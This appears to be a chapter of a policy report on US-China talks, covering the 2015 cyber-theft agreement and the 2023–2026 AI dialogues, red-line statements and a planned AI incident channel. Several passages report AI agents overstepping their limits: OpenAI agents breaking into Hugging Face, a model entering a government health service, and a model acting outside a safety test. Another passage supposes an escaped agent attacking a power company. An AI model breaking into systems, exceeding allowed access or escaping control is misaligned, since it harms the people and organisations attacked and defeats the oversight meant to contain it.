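In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own firms. By then, American and Chinese experts had been discussing cyber security for at least six years without reaching an agreement on spying. The American who ran the main series of talks credits the deal to US indictments and the threat of sanctions. The talks may have helped with less contentious parts of the agreement, such as a hotline. Chinese hacking of foreign organisations began to fall more than a year before the agreement, and by the end of 2018 the US government was accusing China of breaking it.

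### Four unofficial channels

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran the main series of talks jointly with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the research body linked to China's Ministry of State Security. CSIS has said the talks began in 2010, but the organisers' joint statement, quoted by Rosenzweig in *US-China Cyber Dialogue*, dates the first meeting to 2009. They had held six formal meetings by the time they issued the statement, apparently in 2012.

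This series was Track 1.5 because serving officials attended. For the fourth meeting, in Beijing on 30 and 31 May 2011, the Americans brought staff from the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments, according to CSIS (2011). The Chinese delegation included people from the Foreign Ministry, the army, the police ministry and the ministry for information technology.

The organisers also held two exercises that year, described in the Mail & Guardian's *US and China engage in cyber war games* (2012). In the first, each delegation explained how it would respond to an attack by a sophisticated virus such as Stuxnet, which had disabled centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. In the second, the delegations knew the attack had come from the other country. James Lewis, who ran the series for CSIS, said the first exercise went well and the second "not so well".

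Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, attended the June 2012 meeting. He recalls in *U.S. and China in Cyberspace* that both delegations believed their governments wanted to cooperate, but few participants could say what the governments should do. The Americans wanted China to stop stealing intellectual property. The Chinese complained that Washington had ignored a code of conduct that China and Russia had circulated at the United Nations. The participants were not sure how many hotlines the two governments had, though there were at least two, and the Americans considered them useless.

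The joint statement listed areas of general agreement and unresolved issues. According to the statement, the agreements had "directly promoted" cooperation between the two countries. But Lemos (2012) reported in *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying* that the talks had produced no agreement on limiting espionage.

The EastWest Institute, an American non-profit, chose the easier subject of spam. From about early 2010 it worked on this with the Internet Society of China, a state-backed industry association. Spam then made up as much as 90 per cent of all email and often carried malicious software, according to the institute's *Fighting Spam to Build Trust* (2011). The institute's chief technology officer and a director at the Chinese society wrote the *China-U.S. Bilateral Against Spam Report* (Rauscher and Zhou, 2011). The experts recommended an international forum on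 spam and made proposals for network operators, according to ChinaFile's *Fighting Spam to Build Trust*. Neither government had a reason to defend spam, so the experts could agree on it without discussing state hacking.

Microsoft and the Internet Society of China had also held an internet industry forum almost every year since 2007. Passman (2010), a Microsoft vice president, wrote in *The Fourth US-China Internet Industry Forum* that executives, officials and academics gave public speeches and then met in private. The Washington Times (2011) reported that a Republican congressman criticised American participation in the closed 2011 forum, where a senior Chinese censorship official was due to speak. China Daily (2014) reported that more than 150 people attended the seventh forum, held in Washington in December 2014.

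The eighth forum took place on 23 September 2015, two days before the presidents announced their agreement. Lu Wei, the head of China's internet regulator, spoke there about cooperation on cyber security, but only the first hour was open to the press, according to Northwest News Network (2015). Government negotiators had already been working on the agreement for two weeks, so the timing alone doesn't show that the forum contributed to it. In his Senate testimony that May, *US International strategy for Cybersecurity* (2015), Lewis had said that companies could do very little in security negotiations and that China regarded American companies as tools of US policy.

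The National Academies' cyber talks with Chinese military institutes cover crisis management and military uses of hacking, topics China has been reluctant to discuss officially. But the National Academies give no dates, participants or results, so there is no way to tell whether the talks influenced the 2015 agreement.

### What the presidents promised

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), each government promised that it would not use hacking to steal intellectual property, such as trade secrets and confidential business information, or "knowingly support" others who did. The promise covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

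The promise therefore depends on why a government steals something. Under the agreement, Chinese hackers could not take an American company's aircraft designs to help a Chinese competitor, but they could take them to learn about American military aircraft. The break-in would look the same either way, so the Americans would have to find out who used the designs afterwards. The Diplomat's *China-US Cyber Agreements* (2015) made this objection within days of the announcement.

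The agreement left out several other things:

- **Political and military spying.** Hackers had recently stolen millions of personnel records from the US government. American officials privately blamed China, but the promise would not have prohibited the theft.
- **A definition of commercial theft.** Many technologies have both civilian and military uses, and the presidents did not explain how to classify them.
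- **Checks and penalties.** The agreement provided for no inspections and no punishment for a breach.
- **The armed forces.** The United States wanted regular cyber talks between the two militaries, but China refused.

China also admitted nothing. McConnell, of the EastWest Institute, observed in *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* that both governments already denied conducting or knowingly supporting such theft, so the promise restated their existing positions. But according to Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, Xi had accepted a distinction between hacking for companies and hacking for national security, which Chinese leaders had previously rejected. This gave the United States a Chinese promise to cite when it complained.

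In November 2015 the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, adopted the distinction in nearly the same wording at Antalya, Turkey. Burke doubts they would have done so without the agreement between the United States and China.

### The dialogue, the hotline and the experts group

The two governments agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious hacking. This would have been an improvement on 2013, when the FBI sent China's police ministry eleven requests and received two responses, according to Lewis's CSIS paper *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement*.

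A new ministerial dialogue on cybercrime was to review these responses twice a year. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American delegation. China's police, justice and state security ministries took part, along with its internet regulator. The governments also promised a hotline for disputes over requests and a separate group of senior experts to discuss rules for state behaviour.

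The ministerial dialogue met in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016. The experts group met in May 2016, and American officials gave few details afterwards, according to Ching (2016), in *US Focusing Intently on China's Cyber Commitments*. Officials also took almost nine months to set up an email address for exchanging reports of incidents, which attracted some mockery. According to CFR's *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017), the Chinese told American participants in the CSIS talks that the address had handled more than 2,000 incidents by January 2017. Most concerned fake websites, security flaws and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which the two governments could discuss without discussing their own spying.

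### Why did China agree in September 2015?

The order of events helps to separate the possible causes:

- **May 2014:** The US Justice Department indicts five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies. China suspends the two governments' official cyber working group.
- **Mid-2014:** Intrusions by Chinese hackers begin a long decline.
- **April 2015:** Obama signs an order allowing sanctions for serious hacking.
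- **June 2015:** The two governments' annual economic and strategic talks end with 127 listed results, but no cyber agreement.
- **Late August 2015:** American newspapers report that Washington is preparing sanctions against Chinese companies.
- **9–12 September 2015:** Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, negotiates in Washington as Xi's envoy.
- **25 September 2015:** The presidents announce the agreement.
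- **31 December 2015:** Xi puts the army's hackers under a new Strategic Support Force.

The threat of sanctions best explains the timing. In June the governments could not agree, and by late September they had a deal. Wiseman and Dilanian (2015) reported in *US-China agreement on hackers marks progress on cybertheft issue* that, according to American officials, China sent Meng after the sanctions plans appeared in the press. Those officials had an interest in taking credit, but the dates support their account. Fortune (2015) relayed a report that negotiators had reached "substantial agreement" in an all-night meeting and that Washington had put the sanctions on hold. Lewis wrote that there was still no deal two days before the presidents met, so the final terms probably remained open until then.

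The indictments made the threat of sanctions more believable. American officials had given China a paper in December 2013 warning of both measures, and the indictments followed five months later. In his House testimony, *Cyber War* (2015), Lewis said the Chinese had hated the indictments and did not want to repeat the experience with sanctions. He disagreed with the many Americans who had thought the indictments pointless because the officers would never stand trial. The theft of the personnel records added to the pressure, because some Chinese officials feared that the United States would retaliate.

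China's own reforms may have made the promise easier to give. Lewis wrote that local army units stole commercial secrets and sold them to Chinese companies for cash or favours. Xi had reason to stop this trade because he was fighting corruption and tightening control over the armed forces. Some of the hacking groups also attacked Chinese companies, according to The Cipher Brief. The reforms help explain the fall in hacking, but they do not explain why Xi agreed that September, three months before the main reorganisation of the army's hackers.

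There is little evidence that the experts' groundwork produced the promise. Lewis had good reason to praise his own meetings, yet he credited the indictments and the threat of sanctions. He also wrote that until 2015 China had "walled off" any discussion of espionage in the bilateral dialogue. No unofficial draft containing the promise has been found.

The talks could still have helped in smaller ways. Chinese officials heard Americans complain about commercial theft year after year, although American officials made the same complaint through government channels. Segal left the 2012 meeting convinced that the two governments needed official contacts for a crisis, and the 2015 agreement provided for a hotline. But governments often set up hotlines, so this is weak evidence that the talks influenced the agreement.

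### Did Chinese hackers stop?

The best public figures come from FireEye, an American company that investigates computer break-ins. For *Redline Drawn* (FireEye, 2016), its analysts examined 72 groups they suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. The analysts found 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 in the United States and 80 in other countries.

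FireEye counted more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). It counted an intrusion in every month it was active, so these figures can include break-ins that began earlier. Between September 2015 and June 2016, the company found 13 groups breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. It had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013.

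Intrusions began to decline in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye saw a further drop before Xi's visit, perhaps because China wanted to avoid embarrassment. The company attributed the overall decline to Xi's reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure. The indictments came at about the time the decline started, so they are a more plausible cause than the agreement.

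FireEye based these figures mainly on what it could see in its customers' networks, so the count would leave out better-hidden hackers. It also included intrusions of every kind, even ordinary spying on governments. Hackers continued to attack some commercial targets. In early 2016, for example, they viewed files about navigation projects at an American software company, but FireEye did not see them remove any. Navigation technology has both civilian and military uses, so even a confirmed theft might not have broken the agreement.

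The decline may also have largely reflected a change in who did the hacking. The Diplomat (2015), citing the Washington Post, reported that American officials said the army had mostly stopped commercial hacking after the 2014 indictments. Dmitri Alperovitch of the security company CrowdStrike said that most intrusions now came from the Ministry of State Security or its contractors. That ministry took part in the new official dialogue, and its affiliated institute was CSIS's partner in the unofficial one. The Americans therefore had access to the organisation they suspected, but this alone did not give it a reason to stop.

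By November 2017 American officials were worried, and the American delegation to that month's CSIS meeting warned of "backsliding" (Segal 2017, *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*). Chinese hackers seemed to be seeking technologies with military uses, which the agreement might not cover. In July 2018 Lewis still said most people thought the deal was holding, but he expected the trade war to endanger it (Mitchell 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*).

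The US government soon took a harsher view. In November 2018 the US trade representative reported that China was still hacking American companies for commercial information. The next month prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against more than 45 technology companies and several government agencies. They accused the men of working with the Ministry of State Security, and American officials said the campaign appeared to violate the 2015 promise. In July 2021 the Justice Department charged three of the ministry's officers and a contract hacker with stealing research and trade secrets as late as 2018, partly to help Chinese companies.

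China denied the charges, and no American court has tried these defendants. But the accusations fit the earlier evidence that the hacking had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security. Burke suggests several reasons why the agreement weakened. Xi may have regarded it as a personal promise to Obama, or may never have meant to keep it for long. The missing definition also gave China a way to justify theft. Under Donald Trump, American officials increasingly treated economic security as part of national security, which made the distinction harder to defend.

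The agreement was a political commitment between governments, which is level 4 on this report's scale. If the American charges are correct, China broke it within about three years, while relations were getting worse, so it does not count as lasting.

### What remains in 2026

Neither government is known to have formally withdrawn the promise, and the G20 wording still exists. In April 2017 Trump and Xi replaced the official dialogue created in 2015 with a new one on law enforcement and cyber security. The two sides met that October and reaffirmed the earlier commitments, but they appear never to have held another round.

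The CSIS series outlasted the Obama administration. *Three Observations on China's Approach to State Action in Cyberspace* (Sulmeyer and Chang, 2017) describes the tenth round, held in January 2017, which brought American academics and officials together with people from China's internet regulator and its foreign and defence ministries. The Chinese participants insisted that it was almost impossible to prove who had carried out a cyber attack. In November they again refused to discuss military hacking. Segal thought they were still angry about the indictments, so the pressure that helped bring about the 2015 agreement may also have made military talks harder to arrange. It is unclear whether the talks continue.

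The EastWest Institute closed in 2021, and the internet industry forum has attracted little public attention since 2015. Other groups have taken up the subject. A working group run by Harvard's Belfer Center talked with Chinese experts about intellectual property theft and attacks on critical infrastructure, and planned a joint framework for limiting the spread of malicious software, according to the center. Participants at the October 2025 meeting in Guizhou discussed hacking alongside Taiwan and the South China Sea, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The newer talks on AI also cover the risk of AI-assisted attacks.

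## What have unofficial talks on artificial intelligence led to so far?

Unofficial talks on artificial intelligence have produced a glossary, several joint statements by scientists and some useful contacts. Since November 2024 the American and Chinese governments have agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, started a dialogue on AI and promised to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Experts had worked on all these subjects earlier, but there is no public proof that their meetings led to the official steps. An earlier commitment by three Western governments better explains the nuclear statement, and a run of alarming incidents in summer 2026 better explains the reporting channel. All these results are too recent to count as lasting.

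### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing. Its early leaders were John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the Tsinghua centre.

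Allen and Fu described the first rounds in the magazine *Noema* in December 2020. The participants discussed which targets should be off limits to weapons that use AI, and how closely humans should supervise such weapons. In 2024 the two institutions published a glossary of AI terms, much as the nuclear scientists had done for their subject in 2008.

The dialogue has continued through two changes of American president. In *From Geneva*, Hass and Edelman (2026) drew on seven years of taking part in it to discuss the prospects for new government talks. They also discussed both countries' worry that AI will make cyber attacks and biological weapons easier. Both men had worked in Barack Obama's White House, so they knew how to reach officials, as Fu did in Beijing. There is no public record of what the participants told their governments after each round.

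### Four statements by scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior computer scientists and policy specialists from China, North America, Europe and elsewhere. Participants have included the Canadians Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. The participants published a joint statement after each of the first four meetings.

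| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Governments should make developers register the most capable models; developers should spend at least a third of their AI research money on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyber attacks or deceive its developers |
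| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare together for AI emergencies, including by reporting incidents; developers should show that their systems are safe |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Countries should agree on red lines that others can verify; researchers should develop systems that are safe by design |

The Beijing statement is the most specific. A laboratory can test whether a model can copy itself to another computer, so a government could in principle check compliance with that red line before a company releases the model. "Seeking power" is much harder to measure. The signatories compared their task to that of the scientists and governments who worked together during the Cold War to avoid a nuclear catastrophe.

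There are signs that such ideas reached Chinese policy. In September 2024 a national standards committee warned in a new AI safety framework that future systems might copy themselves, acquire outside resources and try to take control from humans. The warning closely resembles the red lines that scientists had agreed in Beijing six months earlier, and several of the Chinese signatories advise the government. But AI safety researchers had written about these dangers for years, so the committee could have learned of them elsewhere.

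In Paris in February 2025, Chinese experts including Fu and Yao presented the China AI Safety and Development Association. It links several Chinese institutions and acts as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. As a new institution, it is at level 3 on this report's scale. The dialogues had given its founders foreign colleagues and a shared agenda, although the foreign institutes were an obvious model too.

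### Company meetings in Geneva

The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had sent people to private meetings with Chinese AI experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that works mainly on the Middle East, arranged the meetings. The White House and the British and Chinese governments knew about them.

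At the meetings, American companies and Chinese experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions discussed the risks of advanced AI and the need to invest in safety research. The leading Chinese AI companies did not attend.

Participants told the newspaper that their proposals had contributed to discussions around two official events, a United Nations Security Council debate on AI in July 2023 and the British AI safety summit that November. China and the United States signed the summit's declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. But the British government had organised the summit and invited China over the objections of some of its own politicians. The participants' claim is plausible, but no published draft or official's account supports it.

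### What Chinese companies have promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company with roots at Tsinghua, was the only Chinese one. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. The signatories promised to do the following:

1. Assess the risks of their most advanced models before releasing them.
2. Define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable.
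3. Explain how they would keep the risk below that point.
4. Stop developing or releasing a model if they could not.
5. Publish a safety framework covering all this by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The three Chinese companies had not published such frameworks by the deadline, and neither had several signatories in other countries. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which make some of China's best-known models, never signed at Seoul.

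In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate safety commitments drawn up by a government-backed Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about the results. These promises resemble the Western ones, but since the alliance has government backing, Chinese regulation shaped them more than conversations with American companies did.

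The United States gave Chinese companies little reason to think that signing the international pledge would improve their standing in Washington. In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed, the US government put the company on a trade blacklist, saying it had helped modernise China's military.

### The first official talks, May 2024

The American and Chinese governments first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed when they met near San Francisco the previous November. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the head of North American affairs at China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one.

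The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting, and none took place while Biden was in office.

In October 2023, shortly before the presidents' decision, Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar, proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that the two leaders discuss AI when they met. Their main precedent was nuclear arms control. Kissinger had seen Xi in Beijing that July, so he could put the idea to him directly, which few scholars can do. But officials in both capitals were already working on AI policy, and the essay's timing is the only public sign of its influence.

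In January 2024, two months after the presidents had agreed to hold government talks, Hass of Brookings and Graham Webster of Stanford published a suggested agenda for them. It could have affected what the officials discussed, but not the decision to meet.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It was a notable step for China, which had suspended its official nuclear talks with the United States that summer.

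The promise is narrow, because a country could still use AI to watch for incoming missiles or to advise a president during an attack. If the software wrongly reported an attack, a human would make the decision but might have only minutes to question the report. The leaders also provided no way to check whether either country was keeping the promise.

The statement can be traced more clearly to official diplomacy than to the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, whose participants had discussed human supervision of weapons for years. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to make the same commitment. The unofficial talks may have helped Chinese officials see that the request was harmless to them, but this is a guess.

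### From the Beijing summit to the Washington summit

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and visited Xi in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's account of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), includes the promise of "strategic stability" that the two governments repeated in September. According to Fudan University (2026), the meeting helped bring AI into a more practical framework for talks between the two governments.

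Journalists disagree about how firm the agreement on AI was. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, writes that the governments had agreed to new talks after the summit but announced few details. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that Trump and Xi discussed the idea in May but did not formalise it. Outside specialists were also cautious. The introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new consultation channels.

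By then both governments had more reason to talk. In April Anthropic had released Mythos, a model unusually good at cyber attacks, and Chow reports that this raised high-level concern in both countries. In July a group of about 700 OpenAI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, among the models that had acted outside the limits of a safety test.

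Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called their teams' exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

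Four days later, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Within hours, Xi said beside him at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg noticed that speakers at the Security Council had used nearly the same words the day before. The phrase had been in China's own proposals for governing AI since October 2023, so Xi did not need to borrow it from them.

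On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said that the presidents had finished their summit "without a formal AI agreement". Late that night, the White House published a list of results that included one.

### One agreement under two names

The agreement has two parts: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China announced the same two parts in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The agreement is a political one between governments, which is level 4 on this report's scale. Nobody can judge until September 2031 whether it is lasting.

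The governments published separate texts with small but awkward differences, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

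"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers usually use the word for a system far more capable than any human, and in that sense an "SI incident" would be much rarer. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese text does not use it. Brookings and Tsinghua wrote their glossary to prevent this kind of confusion.

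The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That could matter for AI too, since soldiers may be the first to notice an incident that looks like an attack.

### How an incident channel might work

Suppose an AI agent that a Chinese company is testing escapes onto the internet and breaks into an American electricity company. The Americans see an intrusion from Chinese computers and suspect the Chinese army. A quick message from Beijing naming the company and the model could persuade them it was an accident. But the message could be a lie to hide a deliberate attack, so the Americans would want technical details they could check.

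Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, told Lim and Kok that such a system would require each government to name contacts, agree on how to classify incidents and set out emergency procedures. Sun argued that the two countries could do this without trusting each other, because they only had to recognise that both were vulnerable.

By mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert or what the other country should do after receiving one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The threshold is particularly hard to choose, because routine reports could bury an urgent one if it is low, and a company or ministry may spend hours deciding whether an incident qualifies if it is high.

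Some incidents have already crossed borders. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read individual patients' records. An American model that did the same to a Chinese ministry would be an obvious case for the new channel, but only if its developer told Washington quickly.

Supporters often compare the channel to the Cold War link between Washington and Moscow, and Berkowitz notes that some have called it a "red telephone". EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche cited the same precedent in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* but warned that the United States and China still have no common criteria for sending an alert. He feared that one country might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

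China's record with hotlines is a more relevant precedent, and it is discouraging. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the bombing of the Belgrade embassy in 1999. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases China was angry and may have wanted to show it. China might respond differently to an AI accident that neither government had intended. The email address set up after the 2015 cyber agreement did carry routine reports.

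### Where did the idea come from?

The Venice statement of September 2024 is the closest unofficial forerunner of the notification system that Bessent proposed two years later. In it, scientists called for national AI safety authorities to work together on reporting incidents and planning for emergencies. The statement could have influenced the proposal, but there is no public evidence that Bessent or his staff used it. Incident reporting is also standard practice in aviation and cyber security, so officials could easily have thought of it themselves.

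The heads of two American AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, asked the Security Council for something similar on 23 September. Bessent had announced the proposal three days earlier, so their speeches could not have inspired it, though either man might have raised the idea privately with the administration before then. Roytburg reports that Amodei wanted countries to start with a simple agreement, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to check each other's promises, and later create a global alert system. Altman also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

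The summer's incidents are a more convincing cause of the proposal, which came within weeks of them. They gave both governments a practical problem that was hard to deny. The experts may still have helped by making the subject familiar to Chinese officials, and Sun's quick and detailed reaction suggests that at least one official had already thought about it.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in November that work on a new round of AI talks had begun on Trump's instructions, Sputnik reported. He expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, according to EconoTimes. The Chinese summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither subject.

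Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Trump told NBC afterwards that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

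The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, which would be a much narrower promise. A missile defence system that fires automatically might violate the first version but not the second. Until the governments publish a text, Bessent's account is the only evidence of the agreement.

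The dialogue may not have taken place on schedule. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, still described the next round as planned for that month, and by early December neither government was known to have announced that it had happened. Abiri suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Officials would have concrete practices to compare, because China already requires developers to register many public AI services, and the German Marshall Fund describes an American review of new models that is voluntary in name.

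*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in December. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a discussion Brookings held in October on how to run the official talks.

### Are the talks a cover for competition?

People in each country suspect the other country of using the talks to get ahead. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones. The commentators also expected more American controls on Chinese AI, whatever the talks produced.

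On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the United States had to keep its lead in AI, but that requiring a human to approve a major military operation had nothing to do with competition.

Chinese leaders object to safety measures that would keep China behind. The foreign minister of Pakistan, which belongs to the AI organisation that China launched in July, similarly warned the Security Council against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology. The worry has some basis, because Amodei has called for slower development while arguing that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. A slowdown that kept the current ranking would suit American companies better than Chinese ones.

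Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, replied that the United States needed talks to find out what China was doing with AI, where it was succeeding and where it was vulnerable. This openly competitive argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also confirms what Chinese sceptics fear. The Pentagon paid for the nuclear strategy talks for similar reasons, and those talks ended because of the disappointment that followed.

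### Accusations of model theft

The theft dispute concerns "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. A company might collect an American model's answers to millions of questions for this purpose. The method is common and often legitimate, for instance when a company makes a smaller version of its own model. American developers forbid competitors to distill their models because doing so lets a rival copy much of a model's ability without paying for the original research.

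In a White House memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They said the Chinese government had probably known. China called the accusation "groundless".

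The Cox Report ended the nuclear laboratories' exchanges in 1999, but the dispute over distillation did not stop the AI talks, which took place 12 days after the agencies' accusation. This may be partly because the talks did not require anyone to share technology. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that the governments could take up distillation later, once they trusted each other more. Leaving distillation out makes the talks easier to hold, but technical exchanges will be difficult while one government accuses the other's companies of theft.

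Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to EconoTimes that the countries begin by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information. For example, they could describe how an accident happened without handing over the model. Even this has risks, since a detailed account of how an agent escaped may teach others how to make an agent that escapes. The engineers who investigated China's failed rockets had the same problem when they explained the failures.

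### Which officials should be in the room?

After the 2024 Geneva talks, some American analysts complained that the diplomat leading China's delegation neither regulated AI nor understood the technology. The complaint was only partly fair, because the delegation also included people from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator.

The 2026 talks are part of the trade consultations, so the Treasury leads for the United States and the Commerce Ministry speaks for China. Neither body supervises the safety of AI models or could quickly find out what a runaway agent had done.

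There are practical arguments for the arrangement. Bessent and He already met regularly, had their presidents' confidence and had maintained the trade truce. A vice premier can also give orders to several ministries. But a dialogue that depends on the trade talks could stop when those talks do, and China has often cancelled unrelated meetings over a dispute. A permanent contact between technical agencies would probably be more likely to survive such a dispute, and the incident channel could become such a contact if the governments give it its own staff.

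### Do American and Chinese AI companies talk to each other?

American and Chinese AI developers have little regular contact that outsiders can see. The Frontier Model Forum, in which leading American developers exchange safety information, had no Chinese member as of 2025. OpenAI stopped serving developers in China in 2024, and Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its models in 2025.

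Staff from AI companies meet Chinese researchers at scientific conferences. In April 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies joined academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. As in Geneva two years earlier, the Chinese participants came mostly from universities and state institutes. The German Marshall Fund reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would attend the White House state dinner for Xi Jinping in September 2026, but such a dinner offers little opportunity to compare safety tests.

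Openly published models provide another kind of contact, because a company can use a Chinese model without speaking to the people who made it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Its staff turned to an open Chinese model instead, as Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council.

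Lim and Kok consider the absence of private companies a gap in the planned alert system. Companies run the models and usually learn of an accident first, so an alert will be late if a company hesitates to tell its own government. Direct talks between companies about how to recognise and stop an escaped agent could help, and the gene synthesis companies showed that American and Chinese competitors can share a safety procedure. But AI developers would have to avoid revealing how their models work, and American ones would also have to make sure their advice did not break export controls. After the September accusations, few American executives are likely to volunteer for such talks.

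## When do unofficial talks change policy, and what do the Soviet cases show?

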